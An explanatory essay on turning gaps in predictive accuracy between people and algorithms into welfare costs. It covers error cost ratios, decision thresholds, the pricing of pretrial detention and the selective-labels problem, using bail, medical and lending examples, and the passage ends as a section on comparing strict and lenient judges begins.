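# How gaps in accuracy between people and algorithms are converted into welfare costs

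## What does a gap in accuracy leave out?

Many consequential decisions rest on a prediction. A judge who sets bail predicts whether the defendant will commit a crime or miss court while free. A radiologist predicts whether a shadow on a scan is cancer, and a recruiter predicts who will do a job well. Algorithms fitted to past cases can make the same predictions, and studies often find that they do so better. The public usually hears about this as a difference in accuracy. For example, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) described a diagnostic tool that was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

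A gap in accuracy has no unit that a patient or a taxpayer would recognise. To convert it into a welfare cost, an analyst has to work out how many people would be healthier, freer, safer or better paid if the more accurate predictor had decided, and then what those differences are worth. This matters for policy because many laws and guidelines require a person to make the final decision. If that person predicts worse than the available algorithm, the requirement may have a welfare cost, though that cost can also be zero or negative.

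### From a risk to a decision

A predictive algorithm usually produces a risk between 0 and 1. To turn that risk into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold and act on every case at or above it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10%, with advanced surgery for women at or above it and a more conservative operation for those below. Of 894 women, 578 were at or above the threshold, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 had a benign one. Of the 316 women below it, 20 had a malignant tumour and 296 had a benign one.

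Statisticians call a table of these four counts a confusion matrix. The 414 are true positives and the 296 true negatives. The 164 are false positives, cases of acting against a risk that would not have come about. The 20 are false negatives, cases of failing to act on a risk that does come about. A few ratios follow from the counts:

- The base rate is the share of all cases in which the bad outcome occurs, here 434 of 894, or 49%.
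- Sensitivity is the share of bad-outcome cases that the decider catches, here 414 of 434, or 95%.
- Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the decider leaves alone, here 296 of 460, or 64%.
- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the decider gets right, here 710 of 894, or 79%.

Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives, so the right threshold depends on how bad each error is. A 10% threshold suits a surgeon who would accept up to nine needless advanced operations for each woman with cancer who gets the operation she needs.

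People also have thresholds, though they rarely write them down. In *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024) studied doctors in China's free pre-pregnancy checkups, who judged which couples had a high risk of an abnormal birth. Among doctors with at least 300 diagnoses, the false positive rate (one minus specificity) averaged 24%, with a standard deviation of 23 points, and doctors ranged from flagging almost no one to flagging almost everyone.

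That spread can produce an accuracy gap by itself. The ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, bows upward, so the average of two points on it lies below it. A cautious doctor and a relaxed one may therefore each read risk just as well as the algorithm, yet look worse than it once a researcher averages their results. Feng and colleagues also found differences in skill, with their algorithm outperforming 46% of the doctors at a 95% level of credibility. But when the point for "the average doctor" sits below the curve, the gap combines differences in skill and differences in caution, and only the difference in skill is a reason to prefer the algorithm's information.

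### Two algorithms with the same accuracy

Accuracy can leave out a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in 1,000 of 10,000 bail hearings, the defendant would commit a new crime if the judge required no bail, so the base rate is 10%. The example assumes that every defendant's outcome is known, though no real court could know this.

| | Judge | Algorithm X | Algorithm Y |
|---|---|---|---|
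| False negatives | 400 | 400 | 900 |
| False positives | 1,600 | 1,100 | 600 |
| True positives | 600 | 600 | 100 |
| True negatives | 7,400 | 7,900 | 8,400 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| Specificity | 82% | 88% | 93% |
| Total cost, if a false negative costs 5 and a false positive 1 | 3,600 | 3,100 | 5,100 |

Both algorithms are five percentage points more accurate than the judge. X spares 500 people a needless bail order and misses no more crimes than the judge. Y spares 1,000 people a needless order, but it also releases 500 more people who go on to offend. X improves on the judge if a false positive has any cost at all, while Y does so only if a false positive costs more than half as much as a false negative. If a false negative costs five times as much as a false positive, Y is considerably worse than the judge.

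Y is worse than making no predictions. A court that never required bail would make 1,000 false negatives and no false positives, for a total cost of 5,000 and an accuracy of 90%, the highest of the options compared here. Van Calster and colleagues make the general point that the further the base rate is from one half, the easier it is to achieve high accuracy by putting everyone in the larger group.

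The gap can even change sign when only the defendants change. If the base rate rises from 10% to 30% while each sensitivity and specificity stays the same, the judge's accuracy falls to 76% and Y's falls to 68%.

Accuracy is itself a measure of cost, in which both kinds of error cost the same. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) restate a known result in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*: if every error costs one half, and R is the average cost per case, then accuracy equals 1 − 2R. Ranking deciders by accuracy therefore treats a needless bail order as exactly as bad as a preventable crime. Few people would agree with that, yet accuracy is widely used. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, ICML (machine learning) and FAccT (algorithmic fairness).

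The usual alternative is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the algorithm ranks a random bad-outcome case above a random harmless one. The AUC doesn't assume that both kinds of error cost the same, but it averages over every threshold, including those nobody would use. For this reason, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which compares AI coding agents by the models they build, warns against converting an AUC gap into money. It compares two models, with AUCs of 0.77 and 0.75, for a hypothetical team that can review only some of its million cases a month. The model with the higher AUC does worse when the team can review the fewest cases.

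Accuracy also doesn't separate luck from poor judgment. A judge who correctly puts a defendant's risk at 5% and releases her has reasoned well even if she turns out to be the one in twenty. Scoring the decision against the outcome still marks it as wrong, a fault that *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) finds in much research on AI-assisted decisions. Luck tends to average out over thousands of hearings, so it distorts a comparison of two deciders less than an assessment of one case. But some false negatives still follow from sound decisions, and no decider, human or algorithmic, could eliminate them all without detaining nearly everyone.

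### The steps from accuracy to welfare

Medicine has had a framework for this problem since 1991, when *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) set out six levels for evaluating a scan. The levels are image quality, diagnostic accuracy, the effect on the doctor's thinking, the effect on the treatment plan, the patient's outcome, and the costs and benefits for society. Success at each level is necessary but not sufficient for success at the next.

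Most evidence is on the lower levels of that ladder. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed research on 173 AI products certified for sale in Europe. Of the 421 papers in their 2023 analysis, 57% assessed diagnostic accuracy. About 24% assessed anything higher, even counting studies that tested only whether radiologists read scans better with the software.

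A similar series of steps converts an accuracy gap into the welfare cost of requiring a human decision. The bail example can illustrate each step with invented figures.

1. The accuracy gap between the judge and X is five percentage points. The gap misleads if the two worked from different cases, or if the judge was pursuing some aim other than the one on which the researcher scored them.
2. Over 10,000 hearings the gap comes to 500 errors, all of them false positives. This count can be badly off when outcomes are missing, since nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done at liberty.
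3. If 60% of those 500 people would have paid their bail and gone home, the errors amount to 200 needless spells in jail. An analyst who skips this step treats every wrong prediction as a harm.
4. At $5,000 a spell, the 200 spells are worth $1 million. A single price can conceal both disagreement about what a day of liberty is worth and large differences between one spell and another.
5. Suppose that judges who saw X's scores would make 1,300 false positives and still 400 false negatives. The law already allows them to look, so only the remaining 200 of the 500 errors, or $400,000, are due to the rule that a judge must decide. The common mistake is to charge the rule with the whole $1 million.
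6. A hundred such courts would bring the total to $40 million. That holds only if the other ninety-nine resemble the one in the study.

One complication is that the bail decision alone does not determine who stays in jail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, point out that in the Wisconsin county they studied, some defendants pay cash bail and leave, while others who owe nothing stay in jail because another authority has asked the jail to hold them.

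Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe prediction models that stay accurate in use but harm patients through self-fulfilling prophecies. If a model gives a group of patients a poor outlook and their doctors withhold treatment as a result, the patients do badly and the prediction looks correct. Measured accuracy would then stay high even though the patients' welfare had fallen.

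A gap in accuracy is hard to convert into a welfare cost because individual errors differ in severity. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) simulates a market in which AI agents choose contracts with either a calculator or a disclosure. The agents with the disclosure took a contract worth less than it cost in 25% of decisions, against 4% for those with the calculator, but the calculator group bought nothing far more often (35% against 10%). Refusing a good offer and accepting a bad one both count as mistakes, but they can cost very different amounts. Accuracy can therefore rise while the remaining mistakes become more expensive, as the paper notes.

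### Three ways of deciding

A human authority mandate is a rule that a person must make the final decision or be able to change it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for some form of human oversight. Their common idea is that an algorithm may assist the official but not make the final judgment alone.

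Estimating the welfare effect of such a rule requires distinguishing the three arrangements that Ben-Michael and colleagues define. In human-alone decisions, the person never sees the algorithm's output. In human-with-algorithm decisions, the person sees a recommendation and can follow or override it. In algorithm-alone decisions, the algorithm's output is the final decision. A mandate forbids only algorithm-alone decisions.

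Comparing a person alone with a person using an algorithm therefore measures the value of the advice, not the cost of the mandate, because the mandate permits both. To measure the cost of the mandate, the usual comparison is between the algorithm alone and a person using it. The more familiar comparison between the algorithm alone and the person alone, which is the kind behind Microsoft's figure, is relevant to the mandate only where the person would otherwise decide without any algorithm. In the bail example, X alone costs 3,100 points and the judge with X costs 3,300, so the mandate costs 200 points, although comparing X with the unaided judge suggests 500. If the judge had used facts missing from X's data to correct some of its errors, the cost for the judge with X might have been below 3,100, in which case the mandate would have reduced the cost.

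Something close to that may have happened in Wisconsin. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests from a trial that randomly gave or withheld the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong about whether a defendant would commit a new crime. Following the recommendation automatically would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge imposed, whether or not the judge saw it. The trial had no algorithm-alone group, so this difference can only be estimated as a range, but the judge had fewer of these false positives across the whole range.

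Few studies allow a comparison of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. Only 171 of the effects came with a test of the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. This gap does not measure the welfare cost of a mandate, because the better performer in some of the experiments may have been the human, and lifting a mandate to let the AI decide would then have made things worse.

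## How are different errors weighed against each other?

The error cost ratio, r, is the welfare cost of one false positive divided by that of one false negative. If r is 0.2, five false positives are as bad as one false negative. In the invented bail court, algorithm Y improved on the judge only if r was above 0.5, meaning that a needless bail order was more than half as harmful as a missed crime. Given a value for r, an analyst can calculate the best threshold and which decision-maker is better, but getting that value is much harder.

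### From a cost ratio to a threshold

Take a single case in which the bad outcome has probability p, and count costs in units of one false negative, so that a false positive costs r. Acting turns out to be a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is r(1 − p). Leaving the case alone turns out to be a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p. Acting is therefore cheaper when

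p > r(1 − p), which is the same as p > r / (1 + r).

The rule can also be used to work out r from a threshold. Anyone who acts at a threshold t behaves as if r were t / (1 − t), even if they have never thought about it. The 10% threshold for ovarian tumours corresponds to an r of 1/9, and a 50% threshold corresponds to an r of 1, the ratio implicit in accuracy.

The rule works only if p is accurate in absolute terms, not just if it ranks cases correctly. If a model reports double the true risk, a surgeon who means to operate at a risk of 10% will operate at a true risk of 5%, as if r were 1/19.

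The two costs also need careful definition, because acting does harm even when it is the right decision. A defendant who would have committed a crime still loses his liberty when a judge jails him. Let D be the harm of detention to the defendant, and C the harm of the crime it prevents. A false positive costs D. A false negative costs C − D, because detention would have prevented the crime but harmed the defendant. Then r = D / (C − D), and the threshold simplifies to D / C.

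Let D be the harm of detaining someone and C the harm of the crime that detention would prevent. If the harm to every detainee counts, detention is justified only when the probability of the crime exceeds D / C. Ignoring the harm to people who would have offended lowers this threshold to D / (C + D). The two thresholds are close when detention is a tenth as bad as the crime, at 10% and 9%, but they are 100% and 50% when detention is as bad as the crime. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, read American law as requiring the higher threshold. On their reading, because the law forbids punishment before trial, a court that weighs the harms of detention against its benefits has to count the detainee's suffering in full.

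### Which decider comes out ahead

Over many cases, a decider's total cost is the number of false negatives plus r times the number of false positives. When one decider makes more errors of one kind and fewer of the other, their total costs are equal at a break-even r. This r is the number of extra false negatives divided by the number of false positives avoided. For Y and the judge, it is the 0.5 given above. X and the judge have no break-even r.

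Decision curve analysis, a method that medical statisticians use to compare prediction models, puts the same calculation in another form. For n cases,

net benefit = (true positives / n) − r × (false positives / n).

True positives and false negatives add up to the number of bad outcomes, so net benefit equals the base rate minus the average cost per case. Ranking deciders by net benefit therefore gives the same order as ranking them by cost. Net benefit has the advantage that a decider who never acts scores zero, so a negative score means doing worse than never acting.

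The ovarian tumour model produced 414 true positives and 164 false positives among 894 women. With r at 1/9, its net benefit is 414/894 − (1/9)(164/894), or 0.443. Advanced surgery for all 894 would have treated all 434 cancers but included 460 needless operations, for a net benefit of 0.428. The difference of 0.014 can be expressed in needless operations. The model misses 20 cancers that surgery for everyone would catch, and at nine to one those are as bad as 180 needless operations. It avoids 296 needless operations, so its net advantage is equivalent to avoiding 116.

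The same formula, applied to 10,000 hearings in the invented bail court, shows how the ranking moves with r:

| Net benefit, in true positives | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 520 | 440 | 280 | −200 | −1,000 |
| Algorithm X | 545 | 490 | 380 | 50 | −500 |
| Algorithm Y | 70 | 40 | −20 | −200 | −500 |
| Bail for everyone | 550 | 100 | −800 | −3,500 | −8,000 |
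| Bail for no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X is the best choice when r is between about 0.05 and 0.55. Below that range a court would do better to require bail from everyone, and above it from no one. Y is not the best choice at any r. It beats the judge once r passes 0.5, but by then requiring bail from no one beats them both. A study that compares only the judge with the algorithm can miss this and report a gain from replacing one harmful practice with a slightly less harmful one.

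The table puts the algorithms at a slight disadvantage because it fixes each one at a single threshold. In an actual decision curve, the threshold changes with r, and so do the counts of true and false positives.

### Comparisons that avoid choosing a ratio

Many studies avoid the need for r by using a matched-rate comparison, in which the person and the algorithm detain, test or hire the same share of cases. Suppose someone lowers X's threshold until it requires bail in 2,200 hearings, as the judge does, and X then catches 700 of the 1,000 people who would offend. The other 1,500 orders are needless. X now makes 100 fewer false negatives and 100 fewer false positives than the judge.

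Those two numbers had to be equal. When the total number of bail orders is fixed, every extra order for a would-be offender means one fewer for someone harmless. Whichever does better in a matched-rate comparison therefore makes fewer errors of both kinds, and no value of r can reverse the ranking. Holding one kind of error fixed has a similar effect. At its original threshold, X makes the same 400 false negatives as the judge and 500 fewer false positives, so it ranks higher for any r above zero.

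This is a good test of who judges risk better, provided that errors of the same kind are about equally bad. Feng and colleagues state that assumption explicitly. Their model lets different doctors weigh errors differently, but each doctor applies the same weights to every patient. The assumption is harder to defend in bail decisions. A judge who releases more thieves and fewer robbers than the algorithm would could allow more crimes but still prevent more harm.

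Matching doesn't measure the size of the gain or determine how to use it. X can spare 500 people a needless order and leave crime unchanged, or it can prevent 100 crimes and spare 100 people. The first option is worth 500r and the second 100 + 100r, so the first is better only if r is above 0.25. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, make this point about pretrial release in New York City, where a better ranking of defendants could reduce crime, jailing or both. They regard the choice as a normative one that policymakers still have to make.

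A matched comparison also sets the algorithm's rate of action equal to the human's, whether or not that rate was sensible. If r is 0.5, X at 2,200 orders has a net benefit of 700 − 750, or −50. This is much better than the judge's result but worse than requiring bail from no one.

Sometimes no match is possible because the algorithm gives only a fixed yes or no. In the trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, the algorithm's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, so the comparison between them depends on r.

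### Why an average human can look worse than every human

A comparison can match its rates properly and still mislead if "the human" is an average of many people. Suppose that sensitivity on an algorithm's ROC curve is the square root of the false positive rate. A relaxed doctor and a cautious doctor each see 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will have a bad outcome. The relaxed doctor flags few patients, and the cautious one flags many.

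| Per 1,000 patients | False positive rate | Sensitivity | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed doctor | 4% | 20% | 80 | 36 |
| Cautious doctor | 64% | 80% | 20 | 576 |
| Average of the two | 34% | 50% | 50 | 306 |
| Algorithm, at the average sensitivity | 25% | 50% | 50 | 225 |

The algorithm predicts risk no better than either doctor, since both doctors are on its curve (the square root of 0.04 is 0.2, and that of 0.64 is 0.8). Their average falls below the curve because the curve is concave. Compared with that average, the algorithm appears to avoid 81 false alarms per 1,000 patients while missing no more bad outcomes.

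The doctors weigh errors differently. The slope of the ROC curve at a decider's chosen point equals r, the harm of a false alarm relative to a miss, times the number of harmless cases per bad one, which is nine here. The slope is 2.5 at the relaxed doctor's point and 0.625 at the cautious doctor's, so they behave as if r were about 0.28 and 0.07. The relaxed doctor therefore acts on risks above 22% and the cautious one on risks above 6.5%. Judged by their own ratios, both doctors do better than the algorithm that seemed to beat them. The relaxed doctor's errors add up to 90 points of harm per 1,000 patients, against 112.5 for the algorithm, and the cautious doctor's add up to 60, against 66.

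The algorithm's advantage is real, however, if the two doctors see the same sort of patients and a single r is right for all of them, because the difference between the doctors is then wasteful. At an r of 1/9, both doctors have a welfare cost of 84 points and the algorithm has one of 75. This saving comes from consistency, so a guideline that told both doctors to act at 10% would achieve it without an algorithm.

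Feng and colleagues' remedy is to compare the algorithm with each doctor separately. They replace a doctor only when there is good evidence that the doctor's point lies below the curve, then choose a point on the curve with no more false positives and no fewer true positives than that doctor had. Good evidence requires many cases, and the median doctor in their data had only about 400. When they tested the resulting mix of algorithm and retained doctors on new cases, sensitivity was 46.6% higher than the doctors' and the false positive rate was 10.1% lower. Since both errors fell, the improvement doesn't depend on r. Differences in caution alone, or in skill alone, could not explain how widely the doctors' points were scattered.

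### The price of a month in jail

For most purposes a matched comparison isn't enough, and someone has to measure the two errors in the same units. For bail, that means comparing the harm of time in jail with the harm of a crime.

One approach is to estimate what defendants would pay to stay out of jail. *Optimal Bail and the Value of Freedom* (Abrams and Rohlfs, 2011) used data from a Philadelphia experiment that randomly varied the bail amounts recommended to judges. Bail is in effect a price for freedom, so how defendants respond to different amounts is evidence of what freedom is worth to them. The typical defendant would have paid roughly $1,000 for 90 days, or $11 a day. Ludwig and colleagues convert this to $2,200 in 2023 dollars for a 115-day stay, or about $19 a day.

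This design has the advantage that real defendants faced real prices, but most of them were presumably poor. A person with $500 can't offer $5,000 to avoid something, however terrible it is, so the estimate reflects how much money defendants had as well as how much they suffered.

Stevenson and Mayson designed their survey to avoid money. Stevenson described it in *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, a podcast episode from the University of Virginia School of Law. Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime. They then chose between, for example, a month in jail and a burglary, and the survey varied the jail term depending on their answer. Finally, they stated how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime. The median respondent equated a burglary with one day in jail, a robbery with three days and an aggravated assault with a month.

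These startling answers don't seem to be exaggerations by people who have never seen a jail. In The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, the two researchers reported that nearly a third of the sample had been incarcerated or had a loved one who had been, and that this group's medians were almost identical to everyone else's. The survey is limited to three crimes and leaves out murder, rape and domestic violence. It also counts only the harm to the detainee and the victim, as the researchers acknowledge in Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, which they wrote with two other scholars who had independently invented much the same method.

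To turn the survey's answers into dollars, an analyst needs a cost for each crime. Some researchers ask people what they would pay for a 10% reduction in local crime, and use the answers to calculate a cost per offence. Others add up victims' losses. NORC's *The Personal Costs of Crime Are Lasting and Unequal* (2024) does this, counting medical and mental health care, lost productivity and property, and the risk of death. It estimates the average harm at $49,491 for an aggravated assault and $58,606 for a robbery. About a tenth of victims suffer losses at least ten times the median, so few victims have losses close to these averages.

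The same 30 days in jail can now be priced in several ways:

| Method | Price of 30 days |
|---|---|
| What defendants would pay (Abrams and Rohlfs, in 2023 dollars) | $570 |
| Survey: as bad as one aggravated assault, at NORC's cost | $49,500 |
| Survey: as bad as ten robberies, at NORC's cost | $586,000 |

The first two prices differ by a factor of 86. The third uses the same survey as the second but converts it into dollars through a different crime, and it is twelve times higher again. This is partly because it treats every day in jail as equally bad, when the first few days may do most of the harm. The survey and the cost estimates also rank the crimes differently. Respondents treated an aggravated assault as ten times as bad as a robbery, while robbery is slightly worse in NORC's figures. Converting the survey into dollars thus brings back much of the noise that its design was supposed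 to remove.

The choice of price can reverse a decision to detain someone. Stevenson and Mayson cite a widely used risk tool whose highest-risk group members had a 2.5% chance of arrest for a violent offence within a month. If each such offence is an aggravated assault, jailing one of them for a month prevents an expected $1,237 of harm. That is more than twice the $570 that a defendant would pay to avoid that month in jail. But on the survey's valuation, the detention does 40 times as much harm as it prevents.

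Neither price covers what happens after release. Dobbie and Yang (2021) estimate that three days of pretrial detention cost a person an average of $29,000 in income over a working life, but they warn that the underlying estimates are noisy. Part of that loss is tax credits and unemployment benefits the person no longer receives, which saves taxpayers money. Even a tenth of the estimated loss would exceed the $1,237, so the case against jailing this group doesn't rest on the survey alone, although the estimate may not apply to the riskiest defendants.

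Yang (2017), in *Toward an Optimal Bail System*, tried to add up all the costs and benefits of detaining the marginal defendant, whom a stricter judge would detain and a more lenient judge would release. She priced a day of freedom at $11 to $140, taking the upper figure from laws that compensate people for wrongful conviction. She estimated the net cost of detention at $55,385 to $101,223, of which lost freedom made up at most $2,015.

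The largest item was crime, at $26,123 to $70,104, and it depends entirely on murder. In Yang's table, detention adds 0.009 murders per defendant, each valued at $4.3 million to $11.6 million, but reduces robberies, assaults and burglaries. Without the murders, the crime item would become a saving of about $10,000 at her low prices and $34,000 at her high ones, the latter enough to make detention slightly better than release. An effect of nine extra murders per 1,000 defendants is very hard to measure, and Yang calls the totals speculative. They are best read as a warning that one rare and expensive outcome can decide this kind of calculation.

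### Pricing errors in healthy years

Errors are often easier to compare in medicine, because both kinds can be measured in health. The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year, which is one year in full health, with years in poor health counted as fractions. If a woman would lose 0.1 of these years from a needless operation or 0.9 from a missed cancer, then r would be 1/9, and neither error would need a dollar value.

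Analysts use dollar values when they want to compare health with something else, such as a hospital's budget. Miller, Cohen and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Incidence and Costs of Personal and Property Crimes in the USA, 2017* that Americans lost 10.9 million healthy years to a year of crime. They value those years at $1.95 trillion, or about $179,000 each. In a PR Newswire release, Miller said that the value federal agencies typically use would raise their total for all costs from $2.6 trillion to $3.4 trillion. That implies roughly $255,000 for each healthy year, though the disagreement between these two values is small compared with the one over jail.

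A value for healthy life also gives a rough check on the jail prices. At $179,000 a year, a month of full health is worth about $15,000. If a month in jail is priced at $570, it takes away only about 4% of that value, which is hard to believe. The survey's figure of $49,500 makes a month in jail as bad as losing more than three months of healthy life. That is high but not absurd, since people can lose jobs and homes while in jail.

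### Whose valuation should count

The weights given to different errors vary partly because they come from different people. There are at least four reasonable choices for whose judgment should set r.

One argument for letting the people affected weigh the errors is that they know the harm best and have to live with it. This argument is very strong in medicine, where the same patient bears both errors. A woman who dreads surgery more than cancer can reasonably ask for a higher threshold for operating than her neighbour would. In bail, the detainee bears the false positive and the victim bears the false negative. Each knows one of the harms well, but neither is well placed to set the ratio between them.

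People also differ in how they weigh incarceration against other harms. Bambauer and Roth (2021), who arrived at the survey method independently, found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid a prison term. Yang argues that a risk tool should predict how much jail would harm each defendant as well as how dangerous the defendant is, since some high-risk people also have the most to lose. That would make r specific to the person and probably more accurate, but it could also mean releasing a defendant with a good job while jailing an equally dangerous one without.

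The public should have a say in how errors are weighed because its members pay for the system and could be harmed by either kind of error. In *Conjoint Analysis of Crime Rankings*, a blog post about ranking crimes by severity, Wheeler argues that police can't serve the public's interest without asking the public what it values. But the answer depends on how the question is asked. Stevenson and Mayson asked respondents to imagine both harms happening to themselves, which echoes John Rawls's idea that fair principles are those people would choose without knowing their own place in society. Stevenson expected that respondents would have had much less sympathy for some other man in jail, because they would assume he had done something to deserve it.

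Public opinion may also conflict with legal tradition. The American Judges Association's *Better to Let a Guilty Man Go Free?* (2015) summarizes research by Nicholas Scurich, who notes that jurists have historically thought it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, while college students seem largely indifferent between the two.

A legislature can decide publicly how to weigh different errors, apply one standard to everyone and protect rights that survey respondents might trade away. Voters can also remove legislators who get it wrong. Legislatures probably have the best claim to make this decision in principle, but they have rarely done so. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson write that they know of no statute or court decision that ties detention to a numerical probability over a set period. The Supreme Court held in *United States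 v. Salerno* (1987) that the government may detain someone when its interest in safety outweighs the person's interest in liberty, but did not say how to weigh the two.

That leaves the judge or doctor, whose valuation applies by default. The best argument for using it is that the decider sees the particular case, including circumstances that no general ratio could anticipate, and has to answer for the result. But deciders also have their own interests. A judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime may face press coverage and lose the job, whereas nobody finds out if the judge jails someone who would have done nothing. Doctors face similar pressures, and Feng and colleagues list fear of lawsuits, financial gain and demands from patients among them. A ratio inferred from such behaviour partly measures the risk to the decider's career, which is a poor guide to welfare. Matched-rate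 comparisons have the same problem whenever they use the human's rate of detention or testing as the benchmark.

It makes sense to take the size of each harm from people who have experienced it and leave the trade-off between harms to the legislature. Until a legislature chooses, an analyst can report the weight at which detention would break even and let readers judge whether they could accept it. Stevenson and Mayson concede that many people feel an arrested person's suffering should count for less than a victim's, since the arrested person may be responsible for the danger. Based on their survey, the law would have to count harm to a detainee at one-fortieth of the same harm to a victim to justify jailing the 2.5% group for a month.

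## How can a decision be scored when its alternative was never seen?

The invented bail court had a complete table of errors. But data from real courts have selective labels, meaning that the outcome is known only for cases decided one way, such as those in which a judge released the defendant. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*.

Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 105 of the 700 miss court. An algorithm would have released a slightly different 700.

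| | Defendants | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and algorithm both release | 600 | 72 |
| Only the judge releases | 100 | 33 |
| Only the algorithm releases | 100 | unknown |
| Both jail | 200 | unknown |

The algorithm's releases would have led to 72 missed court dates plus an unknown number from the 100 people whom only the judge jailed, so its total lies between 72 and 172. The algorithm beats the judge only if fewer than 33 of those 100 would have missed court. The 200 people whom both would jail don't affect the comparison, because the judge and the algorithm get the same score on each of them.

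This is a matched-rate comparison, so each extra missed court date comes with one extra needless spell in jail. If u of the 100 would have missed court, the algorithm's errors cost (1 + r)(u − 33) more than the judge's, in units of one false negative. Whatever the value of r, the sign of this difference depends on whether u is above or below 33. Data from a million more hearings of the same kind would make the 72 and the 33 more precise but would not reveal u.

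Cases with known outcomes are not enough to show that an algorithm would do better than a judge. Of the 600 people whom the judge released and the algorithm would also have released, 12% missed court, compared with 15% of everyone the judge released. But those 600 had passed both screenings, and people released by an algorithm deciding alone would not have been screened by the judge.

Which errors can be counted depends on the decision. Jailing a defendant or refusing a loan prevents anyone from seeing what that person would have done otherwise, so the false positives can't be counted. A biopsy reveals whether the patient was ill, so the uncounted errors are false negatives among patients who weren't tested.

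Hidden errors often hurt a different party from visible ones. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a small-loans company as a graduate student. The company knew whether borrowers repaid when loan officers had approved loans the algorithm would have rejected, but it had no repayment data when they had refused loans the algorithm would have approved. It could therefore see the defaults, which cost it money, but not when it had refused people who would have repaid, which mainly hurt the applicants.

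### Filling in outcomes from similar cases

The simplest remedy is imputation, which fills in the missing outcomes from similar cases. An analyst finds released defendants with the same age, charge and record as the 100 in dispute, and assumes that the jailed defendants would have missed court at the same rate. If that rate is 12%, 12 of the 100 would have missed court, and the algorithm's total is 84, a fifth below the judge's 105.

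Imputation works if the judge's reasons for jailing some defendants and releasing others who look the same on paper had nothing to do with their risk. This is a strong assumption, because the judge's job is to assess risk. The judge may have heard that one defendant had just lost his home, or that another had a sister who would drive him to court. If the judge used such facts well, the jailed defendants are riskier than released defendants with similar files, and the imputed number is too low. Imputation relies on the assumption that the judge knows nothing useful beyond the file, which is one of the main things a comparison of judges and algorithms should test.

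Sometimes there are no similar cases. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. If courts release none of them, a model fitted to released defendants can only extrapolate from people accused of other crimes. This is a problem even if judges have no private information. A common refinement gives extra weight to released defendants of a kind judges seldom release, but it can't help here because the data include no released murder defendants.

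Their own proposal is to trust experts where experts agree. They estimate how likely each case was to get the decision that reveals its outcome, and where that probability is below 5%, they treat the human prediction as the truth. They tried this on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. For calls that a worker chose to investigate, the data showed whether the child went into care within two years. Adding the workers' predictions made hardly any difference in the real data, since workers rarely dismissed a call with near certainty. The researchers then altered the data so that workers confidently and correctly dismissed many more calls. A model fitted only to investigated calls did badly on the dismissed ones, and tests on investigated calls alone could not reveal this.

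Trusting consistent experts may produce a better prediction tool, but it is a poor way to score the experts because it counts all their near-unanimous decisions as correct, including any that rest on a shared prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave that risk to future work. An analyst who made the same assumption about all 100 disputed defendants would put the algorithm's total at 172, and the assumption itself would guarantee that the judge scored better.

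*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), a study of how to predict recovery after cardiac arrest, reports that biomedical researchers very often assume past decisions were right and fill in the missing outcomes to match. When doctors have withdrawn life support from a comatose patient, this assumption makes a pessimistic forecast self-fulfilling. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) instead uses experts' opinions of how such patients would have fared. It argues that neither weighting nor imputation can supply a true answer for a patient whose recovery nobody could observe. Expert opinion can't either, but it makes the guess explicit, so other experts can dispute it.

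### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Some courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges release many more people than others. Random assignment gives judges similar defendants on average, so a lenient judge's records include outcomes for the kind of people a strict judge would have jailed.

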